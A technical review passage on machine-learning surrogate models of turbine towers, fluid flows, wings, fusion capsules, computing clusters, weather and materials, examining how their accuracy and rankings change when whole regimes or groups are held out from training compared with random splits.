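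The two measures may disagree because the regime combines the lightest winds, at 3.5 metres per second, with the strongest, at 24.5. If damage is very low in light winds, errors there could raise the mean relative error but would hardly affect the relative $L^2$ error. The latter would mostly reflect the strong winds, which the network may have predicted well. This is a conjecture, but anyone can test it by scoring the two ends separately, since the public data give the wind speed for every row. The distinction matters to a designer because a large relative error is harmless when the load is negligible, but not in a gale.

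These winds were also the lowest and highest in the turbine's operating range, each only one grid step beyond the training data. FLOATBench therefore tests short extrapolations to the ends of that range, and its results provide little evidence about longer ones.

### Why wind seemed to matter more than waves

When Ribeiro and colleagues averaged the mean relative error within each family of models, it was 6 to 20 times as high for winds outside the training data as for in-train winds, but only 1.1 to 1.4 times as high for waves. Rows with extrapolated winds make up 11 per cent of the test set. If interpolated winds are about as easy to predict as in-train ones, these rows account for 44 to 72 per cent of the overall mean relative error.

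However, the comparison exaggerates the effect of leaving the wind range, because most in-train winds are exact copies of training winds. The 1,728 training simulations contain only 108 different pairs of wind mean and standard deviation, six for each of the 18 training speeds. The researchers evidently used the same six gust records for every sea state at a given speed. Of the 4,740 test simulations, 3,564 combine one of those records with a new sea state, and these make up 96 per cent of the test simulations with in-train winds.

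The factor of 6 to 20 therefore combines the effects of new gusts and of a wind speed outside the training range. A fairer baseline would be the ten interpolated wind records, which are also new to the surrogate but lie inside that range. Comparing them with the eleven extrapolated records would isolate the effect of leaving the training range, although each average would depend on very few records.

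The small effect of waves needs a similar correction, which may remove most of it. Extrapolated winds make up 12 per cent of the rows with extrapolated waves but 9 per cent of the rows with in-train waves. If waves had no effect on accuracy, this imbalance would still produce a ratio of about 1.10 to 1.20, again assuming that interpolated winds are no harder than in-train ones.

One possible reason is that damage to these towers depends much more on wind than on waves. Another is that most of the waves outside the training range occur with winds the surrogate was trained on. The simulations include only the sea states that normally accompany each wind speed, so the result does not extend to severe storms.

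### How the random split treated repeated runs

The random split probably kept the 30 rows of each simulation together but separated the six runs of a condition. Ribeiro and colleagues say that the regime-aware split keeps those six runs together. They describe the random split only as matched in size, but their row counts can be used to check how it grouped the data.

Under the random split, 122,760 test rows were in-train for both wind and waves, and 19,440 were in-train for wind and interpolation for waves. Both numbers are multiples of 180, the number of rows in one condition, but this doesn't show that whole conditions stayed together. A sea state can count as interpolation only if all six of its runs are in the test set, because even one run in training makes the distance to the nearest training sea state zero. The interpolation rows would therefore come in multiples of 180 even if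 the researchers had assigned each run separately, and so would the remaining rows, because the total is also a multiple of 180.

The size of the interpolation group is more informative. It contains 108 conditions. The three possible ways of drawing the test set would give very different numbers:

| What chance assigns to the test set | Expected number of interpolation conditions |
|---|---|
| Single rows | almost none |
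| Whole simulations | up to about 167 |
| Whole conditions | several hundred |

With 73 per cent of simulations in the test set, the chance that all six runs of a condition are there is $0.733^6$, or about 15.5 per cent. That gives 167 of the 1,078 conditions, but some of these would still count as in-train because another sea state lies very close to them, so a total of 108 fits this estimate well. If the researchers had withheld whole conditions, all 790 test conditions would have been missing from training. About three quarters of them would have been interpolation, judging by the spacing of the sea states in the regime-aware training set.

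If this reading is right, about 79 per cent of the test simulations had at least one other run of the same condition in training. Nearly all the test simulations also shared their exact wind record with training runs under other sea conditions. The random-split scores therefore measure how well the surrogate fills gaps among wind records and sea conditions already in its training data. The regime-aware split removed these near-copies and also introduced new regimes, so the threefold rise in error on the reference tower has at least two causes.

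A third split would help separate them. Developers could withhold whole conditions at random, keep the number of training rows the same, and measure how much the error rises while every input is still within its training range. To remove the repeated winds as well, they would have to withhold whole gust records across all sea states.

### Why TabM did worst on new winds

TabM had the highest error of any model family on extrapolated winds at all three towers. Its predictions there were worse on average than even those of the tree models, which were nearly flat. Ribeiro and colleagues report this pattern but don't identify a cause.

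One possible cause is that some models memorised the winds, though this is conjecture. The mean and standard deviation of the wind speed together identify each gust record, so a flexible model could learn each record's damage rather than a general relationship between wind and damage. This would help under the random split, where all the test winds also appear in training, and it fits the result that two TabM versions were among the ten best surrogates on the reference tower in that test. The simple fastai networks would benefit less from repeated winds and lose less when the winds are new, which fits their low overall ranks and their success at the edge of the training data.

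If memorisation is the cause, TabM should also do badly on the ten new wind records inside the training range. If its error rises only outside that range, a likelier cause is how it extrapolates past the last training wind, perhaps too steeply. The TabM average covers six models per tower, all from one collection of settings, so other settings might behave differently.

### The base and the top of the tower

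The best surrogate also depended on the height at which Ribeiro and colleagues measured the error. On the two redesigned towers, the ensemble with the lowest overall error had the lowest error at the base (0.076 and 0.079), but a PyTorch network that ranked 71st and 44th overall had the lowest error at the top. On the reference tower, a fastai network that also used other models' predictions as inputs had the lowest error at the base, and a random forest that ranked 60th overall had the lowest error at the top.

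Many of these changes in rank reflect very small differences in error. At the base of the reference tower, the ensemble ranked seventh with an error of 0.0604, against 0.0601 for the best surrogate. At the top of the first redesign, it ranked second with 0.0531, against 0.0523. There is therefore much less reason to choose a different surrogate for each height than to use a different one at the edge of the wind range.

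The error differed more between heights on the redesigns than on the reference tower. The lowest error at the base was about 45 per cent above the lowest at the top on the redesigns, compared with 32 per cent on the reference tower. The error at the base was slightly below the overall error on the reference tower but above it on the redesigns, so an average over all 30 heights makes the predictions at the base of the redesigns look better than they are.

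### From one tower to another

In a third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained surrogates on two of the towers and tested them on the other, keeping the same range of wind and waves. This tests whether a surrogate can help with a design it has never trained on. The table shows the lowest relative $L^2$ error overall, at the base, and at the top, and each may come from a different surrogate.

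| Tower left out of training | Overall | Base | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second redesign | 0.067 | 0.030 | 0.032 |
| First redesign | 0.098 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| Reference tower | 0.423 | 0.429 | 0.059 |

The low errors at the base of the redesigned towers are weak evidence of transfer. Both redesigns have a base 12 metres wide with walls about 120 millimetres thick, and their lifetime damage there differs by about 2 per cent, so a surrogate trained on one could do well on the other by repeating what it had learned. When the second redesign was the test tower, the surrogate with the lowest error at the base had an overall error of 0.617, nearly the worst, so it had not learned how damage depends on tower shape.

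Surrogates trained on the two redesigns almost completely failed to predict the reference tower's loads. The best had an $R^2$ of 0.07, hardly better than predicting the tower's average load every time, and all but the top two had negative values. The surrogates underestimated damage, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. The best one had a mean relative error of 33 per cent. If every predicted load were a third too low, the predicted damage would be about 30 per cent of the true damage, and a tower that fails after nine months would appear to last more than two and a half years.

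Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the failure to the reference tower's unusual shape and wide range of damage. At its base, the damage is about forty times that of either redesign. Its diameter and wall thickness there also occur in the redesigned towers, but higher up, so the surrogate has to predict for a new combination of familiar values. Resonance may also contribute. The inputs do not include the tower's natural frequency, and neither redesign sways near the frequency of the passing blades, so the training data contain no examples of resonance. The resonance explanation is also a conjecture, which developers could test by adding the natural frequency as an input and training on at least one other tower close to resonance.

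Success at one kind of extrapolation also need not carry over to another. A version of TabM had the lowest overall error for both redesigned towers, although TabM was the worst family on new winds. If TabM does memorise gust records, that could explain the difference, because the three towers probably share the same records, as their regime counts depend on the measured winds and are identical. The fastai network that did best in the double-extrapolation regime was more consistent across the two kinds of test, coming third, fourth and third in the transfer rankings.

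### How firm the rankings are

The published confidence intervals are too narrow because Ribeiro and colleagues resampled single rows rather than whole simulations. For the first redesign under the regime-aware split, their 95 per cent intervals are 0.0688 to 0.0696 for the ensemble and 0.0707 to 0.0716 for the runner-up, which do not overlap. If the correlation within simulations were 0.8, the intervals would need to be five times as wide and would overlap, although a direct comparison on the same simulations might still separate the two surrogates. On the reference tower, the published intervals of the first three surrogates already overlap.

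The gap in the double-extrapolation regime is much larger than these differences, but it comes from at most 11 different winds. Agreement between the three towers adds only limited confirmation, because they probably share those winds and two of them have similar designs. The winning network was also the best of about 95 candidates, so its score probably overstates its accuracy somewhat. Simulating new gusts at 3.5 and 24.5 metres per second would be a good way to test whether its lead is real.

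The simulations cover normal power production, with wind and waves from the same direction. They leave out faults, start-ups, shutdowns and storms in which the turbine stands still. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that the damage values cannot replace the analysis needed to certify a tower. All three towers belong to one design family and share a platform.

The rankings do not measure the error in lifetime damage, which is what a designer would mainly want to know. They count every row equally, but lifetime damage depends on how often each condition occurs and how much damage it does. A surrogate could be badly wrong in light winds and still predict the tower's life well. It could also have a good average score but underestimate damage in the few conditions that cause most of it. The public data include the weight of every condition, so developers can add up the predicted damage over 25 years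 and compare the total with the simulator's.

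## When do surrogates of flow, structures and weather fail on held-out conditions?

Surrogates mostly fail when the held-out conditions change how the system behaves and the training data contain no similar case. When the new conditions only make a familiar pattern larger or faster, the error may hardly rise. Distance from the training data alone does not reliably predict failure. The wind-turbine surrogates lost accuracy one grid step beyond their data, while some of the surrogates below remained almost as accurate much further from theirs.

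### A flow that rescales and a flow that changes

*No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions* allows the most direct comparison, because it trains the same eight types of surrogate on two simulated flows. The first is the thin film of liquid between a rotating silicon wafer and a polishing pad, simulated 100 times at rotation rates from 60 to 120 revolutions per minute. The random split tests on 15 randomly chosen simulations, and the regime-aware split tests on the 15 with the fastest rotation. If the rates are evenly spread, the training data in the regime-aware split stop at about 111 revolutions per minute.

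Polishing depends on the shear stress that the liquid exerts on each part of the wafer, added up over the run. The table gives the relative error in this sum for four of the surrogates. A one-pass model predicts the whole run at once, and a step-by-step model predicts each moment from the one before.

| Surrogate | Random split | Fastest rotation held out |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass model of the full flow | 2.7% | 3.2% |
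| One-pass model of a compressed flow | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Step-by-step model with memory | 13.0% | 12.3% |
| Step-by-step plain network | 42% | 178% |

Five of the eight surrogates had a slightly lower relative error on the held-out rotation rates than on the random test. Faster rotation mainly rescales this linear flow, and rescaling doesn't change the relative error. The best model's velocity error, measured in standard deviations, rose by 30 per cent, from 0.235 to 0.306, but the held-out flows are also about a quarter faster than average. If both errors were divided by the same standard deviation, the extra speed accounts for most of the increase.

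A surrogate can fail to follow even a simple physical rule, as the plain network did. Its error of 178 per cent is the average of three training runs, with a standard deviation of 211 percentage points, so one run probably diverged and the others did much better. A developer who trained it only once could easily have missed the problem.

The second flow is the wake behind a cylinder in a channel. Once the Reynolds number passes about 47, vortices break away from alternate sides of the cylinder and the flow oscillates by itself. The 920 simulations combine 46 inflow speeds with 20 schedules for starting the flow. The random split holds out 138 simulations for testing, and the regime-aware split holds out the 200 with the ten highest speeds. The table compares the step-by-step model that did best on the held-out speeds with the one-pass model that did best on the film. The last two columns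 give the share of the oscillation's energy that the prediction retains.

| Surrogate | Velocity error, random | Velocity error, held out | Energy kept, random | Energy kept, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step model with memory | 0.34 | 1.29 | 90% | 75% |
| One-pass model of the full flow | 0.66 | 1.10 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The step-by-step model's velocity error almost quadrupled, but it still predicted the frequency of the vortices to within 1.5 per cent and kept three quarters of their energy. Its main fault was that the predicted vortices drifted out of step with the real ones. The one-pass model had the lower velocity error on the held-out speeds, even though it predicted almost no vortices.

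This odd ranking follows from how a pointwise error treats an oscillation. Suppose the true velocity at some point is a sine wave of amplitude $A$. A flat prediction has a root-mean-square error of $A/\sqrt{2}$. A prediction with the right amplitude and frequency that is out of step by an angle $\varphi$ has an error of

$$\sqrt{2}\,A\,\left|\sin(\varphi/2)\right|$$

The realistic prediction scores worse than the flat one when it is more than a sixth of a cycle early or late. At half a cycle, its error is twice that of the flat one. Some of the held-out predictions were close to half a cycle off, because the wake can settle into either of two mirror-image patterns half a cycle apart. In 63 of the 200 cases, the mirror image of the step-by-step model's prediction was closer to the truth than the prediction itself. Scoring each case on the closer of the two would lower the model's error by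 14 per cent, to about the level of the one-pass model.

The study also traces the lost energy and the velocity error to different parts of the surrogate. The step-by-step model works on a compressed version of the flow. Compressing and restoring the true flow, without predicting anything, kept 91 per cent of the oscillation's energy on the random test and 74 per cent on the held-out speeds, so compression accounts for essentially all the lost energy. Compression alone produced a velocity error of only 0.29 on the held-out speeds, so most of the full model's error of 1.29 must come from the time-stepping.

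### A failure inside the training range

The one-pass model failed to reproduce the vortices even on the random split, where all the test speeds also occur in training, because the training speeds are too widely spaced. Vortices shed faster at higher inflow speeds, so wakes that start in phase at different speeds gradually drift out of phase. Three seconds into the run, wakes at neighbouring training speeds differ in phase by 0.79 of a cycle on average. A one-pass model has to infer the phase from the inflow speed, which it cannot do reliably when the phase shifts by more than half a cycle between neighbouring training speeds. It averages over the possible phases instead, which cancels the oscillation.

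According to the study's calculation, 72 speeds rather than 46 would be needed at three seconds, and more at later times. So a test point can lie between two close training points and still be hard to predict if the output changes quickly enough. The step-by-step model avoids this problem because it takes the phase from its previous prediction. A random split can reveal the failure, but only with a suitable measure. It was immediately clear from the energy of the oscillation, whereas the one-pass model ranked fourth of eight on velocity error.

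The 200 held-out wakes share ten inflow speeds, so they provide less evidence than 200 independent cases would. The simulations are also two-dimensional, but real wakes become three-dimensional at these Reynolds numbers.

### Higher Reynolds numbers in a steady flow

Holding out high Reynolds numbers also raised the error in a flow that never oscillates. In *3D Neural Operator-Based Flow Surrogates around 3D geometries*, Rabeh, Krishnamurthy and Ganapathysubramanian (2025) used 1,000 simulations of a closed box with a sliding lid and an object inside. Each of the 100 objects, such as rings, cubes and ellipsoids, was simulated at ten Reynolds numbers between 10 and 1,000. In the regime-aware split, the surrogates train on the lower 80 per cent of that range, up to about 800, and are tested on the rest. As the Reynolds number rises, more circulating regions appear around the objects.

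Rabeh and colleagues compared two versions of DeepONet, a network with one part for the flow conditions and another for the position in space. One version also receives the distance to the object's surface. They trained both in four ways. The table gives the relative $L^2$ error in velocity for two of these, one that fits the velocities and one that fits their gradients together with the velocities on the walls of the box.

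| Surrogate | Trained on | Random split | High Reynolds numbers held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| With surface distance | gradients | 5.8% | 17.8% |
| With surface distance | velocities | 8.7% | 32.5% |
| Plain | velocities | 16.9% | 25.7% |
| Plain | gradients | 18.4% | 28.8% |

The same surrogate was best under both splits, but its error was three times as high on the held-out test as on the random one. The random split also understated the benefit of training on gradients, which lowered the error of the network with surface distance by 3 percentage points on the random test and by 15 on the held-out one.

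Rabeh and colleagues' results contain an exception to their claim that the network with surface distance did better under every training method. When both networks were trained on velocities, the plain one had lower error on the held-out flows, for both the velocities and their gradients, although its error on the random test was twice as high. The network with surface distance was still more accurate close to the object's surface. Across all eight combinations of network and training method, the rank correlation between the two splits is 0.74, so a developer would have lost little here by choosing the winner of the random split.

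A check on the physics did not reveal the higher error on the held-out flows. An incompressible fluid has to flow into any small region as fast as it flows out, and Rabeh and colleagues measured how far the predictions violate this. For the best surrogate, the violation was slightly smaller on the held-out flows than on the random test. Penalizing violations during training reduced them by about 30 per cent but raised the velocity error under both splits.

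### New speeds and angles for wings

AirfRANS, a public data set of 1,000 simulated flows around wing sections, has included regime-aware tests since its release. In *AIRFRANS*, Bonnet, Mazari and colleagues (2022) varied the shape of the section, the Reynolds number from 2 to 6 million, and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) from −5 to 15 degrees. They defined four tasks, two of which use random test sets, with 800 or 200 training cases. In the Reynolds-number task, models train on flows at 3 to 5 million and are tested on flows below and above that range. In the angle task, models train on −2.5 to 12.5 degrees and are tested on angles outside that range.

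The first published scores came from models trained with the wrong loss function, which gave no separate weight to the wing's surface. A 2023 update added corrected results. For GraphSAGE, a network that passes information between neighbouring points of the simulation mesh, the average lift error with 800 training cases fell from 52 to 15 per cent. The table gives GraphSAGE's corrected scores. The last three columns are mean squared errors on outputs scaled to a variance of about 1, so a model that always predicted the average would score about 1.

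| Task | Training cases | Lift error | Horizontal velocity | Surface pressure | Turbulent viscosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, large | 800 | 15% | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| Random, small | 200 | 15% | 0.019 | 0.140 | 0.052 |
| Reynolds number | about 500 | 43% | 0.119 | 0.125 | 0.151 |
| Angle of attack | about 750 | 25% | 0.056 | 0.236 | 0.471 |

(The training sizes of the last two tasks assume that the simulated conditions are evenly spread.)

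The two held-out regimes affect different outputs. New Reynolds numbers, which in these simulations mean new air speeds, increased the error most for horizontal velocity. New angles mainly increased the error for pressure and turbulent viscosity, a measure of how strongly turbulence mixes the air. For turbulent viscosity, the error at new angles was 22 times as high as on the large random task. A developer who needs only the lift would lose much less accuracy.

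The small random task controls for the amount of data. Cutting the training set from 800 to 200 cases raised the error in surface pressure about as much as holding out the outer Reynolds numbers did, so part of the surface-pressure gap in the Reynolds-number task may come from its smaller training set. The error in horizontal velocity, however, hardly changed with less data but rose more than sevenfold with new Reynolds numbers.

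Bonnet and colleagues care most about whether a surrogate ranks wing sections correctly, since a designer wants the best one. For lift, GraphSAGE's rank correlation with the true order fell only from 0.996 to 0.971 on new Reynolds numbers and 0.989 on new angles. For drag, the correlation was just 0.19 on the large random task, so the random test was enough to reject the surrogate for ranking by drag. The drag correlation rose to 0.53 on new angles, probably because that test set combines the two ends of the angle range, where drag differs so much that even a poor surrogate can rank many of the cases correctly.

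The best model for predicting lift also depends on which condition is held out. Of the four models, PointNet, which treats the mesh as a cloud of points, had the lowest lift error on new Reynolds numbers (38 per cent) and the highest on new angles (44 per cent). However, its lead on Reynolds numbers is within the variation between training runs.

Later models have improved on these scores. In *Towards scalable surrogate models based on Neural Fields*, Catalani, Fesquet and colleagues (2025) introduced MARIO, a network that predicts the flow at any requested position instead of on a fixed mesh. With 200 training cases, its error in surface pressure was 0.027, which they compare with 0.147 for the best of the original models. That figure predates the correction, and the best original model now scores 0.084, so MARIO's error is lower by a factor of about three, not five. The paper reports only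 the small random task from AirfRANS, so it is unclear whether the improvement extends to new Reynolds numbers and angles.

Their second data set does involve some extrapolation. It consists of 149 simulations of a complete airliner, with varying speed, angle of attack and positions of four control surfaces. MARIO was trained on 105 of these and had an average lift error of 3.1 per cent on the other 44. For test cases inside the training ranges, the error was below 0.5 per cent. The largest pressure errors occurred at two corners of the range, one with the lowest speeds and angles of attack and the other with the highest.

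The errors at these two corners probably have different causes. At high speed and a high angle, a shock wave forms across the wing, and MARIO predicted it in the wrong place. Air pressure jumps at a shock, so even a small error in its position produces a large local pressure error. At low speed and a negative angle there is no shock, but the lift is close to zero, and dividing by it inflates the relative error. Catalani and colleagues also found higher pressure errors at this corner, so the near-zero lift cannot be the whole explanation.

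### Small gaps in concrete and fusion capsules

In *Field-level prediction of mid-plane stress tensor fields in concrete target penetration*, the gap between training and held-out conditions was small because the surrogate predicted poorly on both. The surrogate predicts how stress spreads through a concrete block after a steel projectile hits it. The data cover 400 cases, with four impact speeds and 100 random arrangements of the stones in the concrete. The surrogate never trained on the highest speed, 200 metres per second.

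The surrogate's relative $L^2$ error was 0.70 on new stone arrangements at the training speeds and 0.75 at the held-out speed. Both errors are large, since predicting zero stress everywhere would give an error of exactly 1. The ratio between them, 1.07, is one of the lowest in any of these studies, but the surrogate's predictions had little detail to lose at a new speed. They were close to an average over all the stone arrangements and explained only 3.5 per cent of the variation between them. When the surrogate ran forward from its own output, the overall stress level reached about a quarter of the true peak.

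The choice of input affected the surrogate's error more than the headline figures show. The main version receives the three latest snapshots of the stress field, so it can infer which way the stress is moving. A version given only the latest snapshot had an error of 0.73 at the training speeds and 0.95 at 200 metres per second, and its predictions diverged when it ran forward. That last test used only two stone arrangements, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

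The fusion-capsule study by Liu and colleagues is a better example of a small gap. Their surrogate predicts the logarithm of the factor by which heat from fusion reactions multiplies a capsule's energy output. The basic version did about equally well on random designs and on the outer 20 per cent, which in twenty dimensions lie barely farther out than the rest. The results with added physical information are more informative. A second model first predicts the density, temperature and pressure of the burning fuel from the design, and the surrogate uses these predictions as extra inputs. For reference, Liu and colleagues also gave the surrogate the true conditions from a simulation. The table gives the mean squared error with 1,000 training designs.

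| Inputs | Random split | Outer designs |
|---|---|---|
| Design only | 0.204 | 0.199 |
| Design and predicted fuel conditions | 0.081 | 0.093 |
| Design and simulated fuel conditions | 0.011 | 0.011 |

With the design alone, a typical prediction is wrong by a factor of 2.8. Using predicted fuel conditions reduces that to about 2 under both splits, and using simulated ones reduces it to 1.3. The error with simulated conditions (last row) is the same under both splits, so the relationship between fuel conditions and energy output evidently carries over to the outer designs. Predicting the fuel conditions from the design gets harder, with errors about a fifth to a quarter higher on the outer designs. Splitting a prediction into physical stages like this lets developers find which stage fails to extrapolate.

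The result was weaker than average for the most powerful capsules. Liu and colleagues compared the burning-fuel conditions with another set of intermediate quantities, taken from the moment when the capsule is collapsing fastest. For capsules that multiply the output more than a hundredfold, using the burning-fuel conditions lowered the error by 36 per cent on random designs but raised it by 1 per cent on outer designs. The predicted conditions also helped less under extrapolation in a second family of 3,000 capsules made of other materials.

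### Thresholds in computer hardware

Regimes also occur in computers. *HOW FAR DOES A RANDOM FOREST GENERALIZE FROM A 54-RUN LAMMPS+SPICA BENCHMARK?* (Pedersen, Ramalho and Andrijauskas, 2026) trains a random forest to predict how long a molecular simulation takes on a cluster. The user can spread the work over one to eight machines, called nodes, and divide each node's 128 cores between processes and threads within a process. The data contain 18 set-ups with three runs each. The forest's average error was 4 per cent, but this was measured on the runs it had trained on, which is an even weaker test than a random split.

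For the regime-aware test, Pedersen and colleagues held out one value of a setting, trained the forest on every possible combination of smaller values, and checked whether it picked the fastest of the held-out set-ups. It succeeded every time for two and four threads per process and never for eight. It also succeeded in 96 per cent of trials at 128 processes, but in only 22 per cent at 256. They attribute these drops to hardware boundaries combined with the flat predictions that forests make beyond their training data.

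Their measured run times allow a more specific explanation. The table gives the average time in seconds for 16 of the 18 set-ups.

| Nodes | 1 thread | 2 threads | 4 threads | 8 threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 9.4 | 8.3 |
| 8 | 14.2 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 4.5 |

With one, two or four threads, a single node is always fastest. With eight threads, eight nodes are fastest. One node is fastest in every training example for a forest trained on one, two and four threads, so the forest wrongly predicts one node for eight threads. Its predictions at two and four threads were all correct, but repeating the fastest node count from the training data would have been enough to achieve that.

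The rows follow the same pattern. On one node, fewer threads are faster, while on two or more nodes eight threads are fastest. The forest failed its only two-node trial, where all the training runs used a single node. It picked correctly in two of three trials at four nodes and in six of seven at eight. Exactly one trial in each of those groups used only single-node training data, so the counts are consistent with the forest failing only when it has no multi-node training runs. If so, training runs on at most two nodes were enough for it to choose correctly at eight.

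With 256 processes, the forest picked the fastest of three set-ups less often than the 33 per cent expected from random choice. With 512 processes, it picked the faster of two set-ups in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected from random choice. The reported 100 per cent rate for including the fastest set-up in its top two choices is automatic in this case, because there were only two set-ups.

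### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Machine-learning weather models stand in for slow physical simulations of the atmosphere, and the weather events that matter most to the public are often the rarest. In 2025, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested one such model, FourCastNet, on tropical cyclones in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They use "gray swan" to mean an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the training data. FourCastNet is a neural network that forecasts weather over the whole globe, and they trained separate versions of it on a reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2015.

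Sun and colleagues trained one version of the model on all the data and another on data without any cyclones of Category 3 to 5, which have sustained winds of at least 178 kilometres per hour. For a third version they removed these storms only from the North Atlantic, and for a fourth only from the western Pacific. They then tested all four on Category 5 storms, with winds of at least 252 kilometres per hour, from 2018 to 2023.

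All the versions forecast global weather about equally well. Strong cyclones cover a tiny part of the globe for a few days a year, so they barely affect a global average. But the version trained without strong cyclones predicted much weaker storms than the Category 5 storms it was tested on. It could not extrapolate to them from the weaker storms in its training data.

The versions trained without strong storms in one basin did better. They had some skill on Category 5 storms in that basin, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. This surprised Sun and colleagues because the inputs implicitly contain each storm's rough location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean. The skill was only partial, so storms from another basin are an imperfect substitute for local ones.

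Sun and colleagues tested every version of the network on the same storms and changed only its training data, so the difference in accuracy must come from the training data, apart from chance variation between training runs. This is an advantage over most of the other studies here. Holding out high Reynolds numbers, for example, changes the test cases as well as the training data, and the new test cases might be harder for any surrogate.

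Tests on record-breaking weather gave similar results. Also in 2025, Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues compared the machine-learning models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with the main physical forecasting model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The machine-learning models had outperformed the physical model on standard benchmarks, but the physical model had smaller errors on record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast ranges. The machine-learning models predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and their errors grew with the margin by which the record was broken.

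That pattern resembles the flat predictions a regression tree makes beyond its training data, although these models are neural networks. A physical model has no such training range, because its equations apply to record temperatures as they do to ordinary ones. All four machine-learning models in these two studies date from 2022 or 2023, so newer ones may handle records better. The cyclone experiment depends less on the particular model, because any network trained the same way would have the same gap in its training data.

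### Distance, new physics and missing analogues

If distance from the training data were the main cause of failure, error should rise with that distance. The table compares the two for the tests that hold out a single variable. Distance is how far the farthest test value lies beyond the training range, divided by the width of that range. The error ratio is the held-out error divided by the random-split error. It uses the surrogate with the lowest random-split error, except for the wake and the concrete, where it uses the main surrogate discussed above.

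| Held-out variable | Distance | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack (lift) | 17% | 1.7 |
| Rotation rate of the film | 18% | 1.2 |
| Reynolds number in the box | 25% | 3.1 |
| Inflow speed of the wake | 29% | 3.8 |
| Reynolds number of the wing (lift) | 50% | 2.9 |
| Impact speed on concrete | 54% | 1.1 |

Longer extrapolations tend to have higher ratios if we exclude the concrete, where the error was already close to that of an empty prediction. But five comparisons from three studies, with different outputs and error measures, cannot establish a trend. The film and the wake differ in extrapolation distance as well as in physics, so distance may explain part of the contrast between them. Testing the film at twice its highest rotation rate would help separate the two explanations. If the gap is small because the equations are linear, the relative error should stay low even at that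 rate.

The explanation that held-out conditions involve new physics fits more of the failures, including the misplaced shock on the airliner and the extra circulation in the box. But it is easier to apply after a surrogate has failed than in advance. Vortices occur throughout most of the wake's training data, so the held-out speeds introduced no new phenomenon, only faster and stronger vortices. Before testing, it is more useful to ask whether a known rule connects the held-out outputs to the training outputs, as proportionality does for the film. If one does, the developers can build it into the surrogate or check that the surrogate has learned it.

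The evidence for missing analogues is stronger, because two of the studies varied the training data and kept the test fixed. Training on strong storms in one ocean gave FourCastNet some skill on the strongest storms in another, and the random forest seems to have needed only a few multi-node runs in its training data. In both cases, the helpful examples differed from the test cases in location or number of nodes but shared the relevant mechanism. Developers who lack the compute to simulate the regime they care about may therefore gain more from a few less demanding cases with the same mechanism than from many more in ordinary conditions.

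## Do materials and general machine-learning benchmarks show the same failures?

Models of materials fail much as engineering surrogates do. Withholding a chemical element or family can multiply the error and change which model is best, but mainly when the training data contain nothing similar. On general machine-learning benchmarks, most of which involve classifying images, text or table rows, accuracy also falls on withheld groups, but the ranking of models often stays about the same. Recent studies have found more exceptions to this stable ranking than earlier ones did.

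### Superconductors and the first cluster tests

Materials databases contain many near-copies because chemists who find a promising compound go on to make variants of it. *Can machine learning identify the next high-temperature superconductor?* (Meredig, Antono and colleagues, 2018) introduced leave-one-cluster-out testing to deal with this. One task was to predict, from a chemical formula, the temperature below which a material superconducts. If the training set includes a single copper-oxide superconductor, a model can predict the temperatures of all the others by looking up that one.

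They compared a random forest, a linear model and a nearest-neighbour model, which is a lookup table of this kind. The results table gives the median correlation between predicted and true values, first for random splits and then for withheld clusters.

| Data set | Random forest | Nearest neighbour | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductors | 0.87 → 0.30 | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.76 → 0.30 |
| Thermoelectric materials | 0.52 → 0.23 | 0.45 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.10 |
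| Steel fatigue strength | 0.99 → 0.24 | 0.96 → 0.05 | 0.98 → −0.41 |

When clusters were withheld, the lookup table overtook the random forest on superconductors, but the forest stayed ahead on the other two data sets. Scores also varied with the number of clusters. On superconductors, the standard deviation was 0.11 to 0.13 for the two leading models, so the lookup table's lead of 0.20 is somewhat uncertain.

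The drop in accuracy is much clearer than the change in ranking. The model predicted a high transition temperature for yttrium barium copper oxide, a well-known high-temperature superconductor, when its training data included other copper oxides. Without them, it predicted a below-average temperature, and a laboratory using the model to choose compounds would not have chosen this one.

Meredig and colleagues also showed that the result depends heavily on the number of clusters. They made artificial data in three tight groups and varied the number of clusters from 2 to 10. The random forest's median correlation was 0.97, but its standard deviation was 0.81, because the score collapsed when the number of clusters matched the number of groups. With more clusters than groups, the algorithm has to split a group, and parts of it stay in the training data. A median over all the settings can therefore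 hide the low score from the one setting that withholds a whole group.

Uneven cluster sizes also affect the scores. Durdy and colleagues found that random forests that did well on random splits often learned nothing useful when ordinary clusters were left out of training. This happened less often with their more even clusters, so some apparent failures to extrapolate were probably caused by too little training data. But evening out the clusters might also split a chemical family and leave close relatives in training, which would raise the scores even if the models were no better at extrapolating. Durdy and colleagues acknowledge that more even clusters don't necessarily make more chemical sense.

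### Withholding groups that chemists can name

The software presented in *MatFold* (Witman and Schindler, 2024) withholds whole crystal structures, compositions, sets of elements, single elements or types of crystal symmetry. It doesn't use clustering, so the split does not depend on how a model represents the materials. One of the paper's data sets contains 58,332 surfaces cut from 3,716 crystals. A random forest predicts each surface's work function, the energy needed to pull an electron out of it.

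| What the test withholds | Average error (meV) | Increase over random split |
|---|---|---|
| Random surfaces | 94 | – |
| Whole crystals, compositions or sets of elements | about 110 | 17% |
| One element | 149 | 59% |
| Types of crystal symmetry (space groups) | 219 | 133% |

The order of the last two rows was reversed for a second property, the energy needed to remove an atom from a crystal. The model was a graph neural network, which represents atoms as points and their bonds as links. Its error on unseen elements was about 2.5 times its random-split error and nearly double its error on unseen symmetries.

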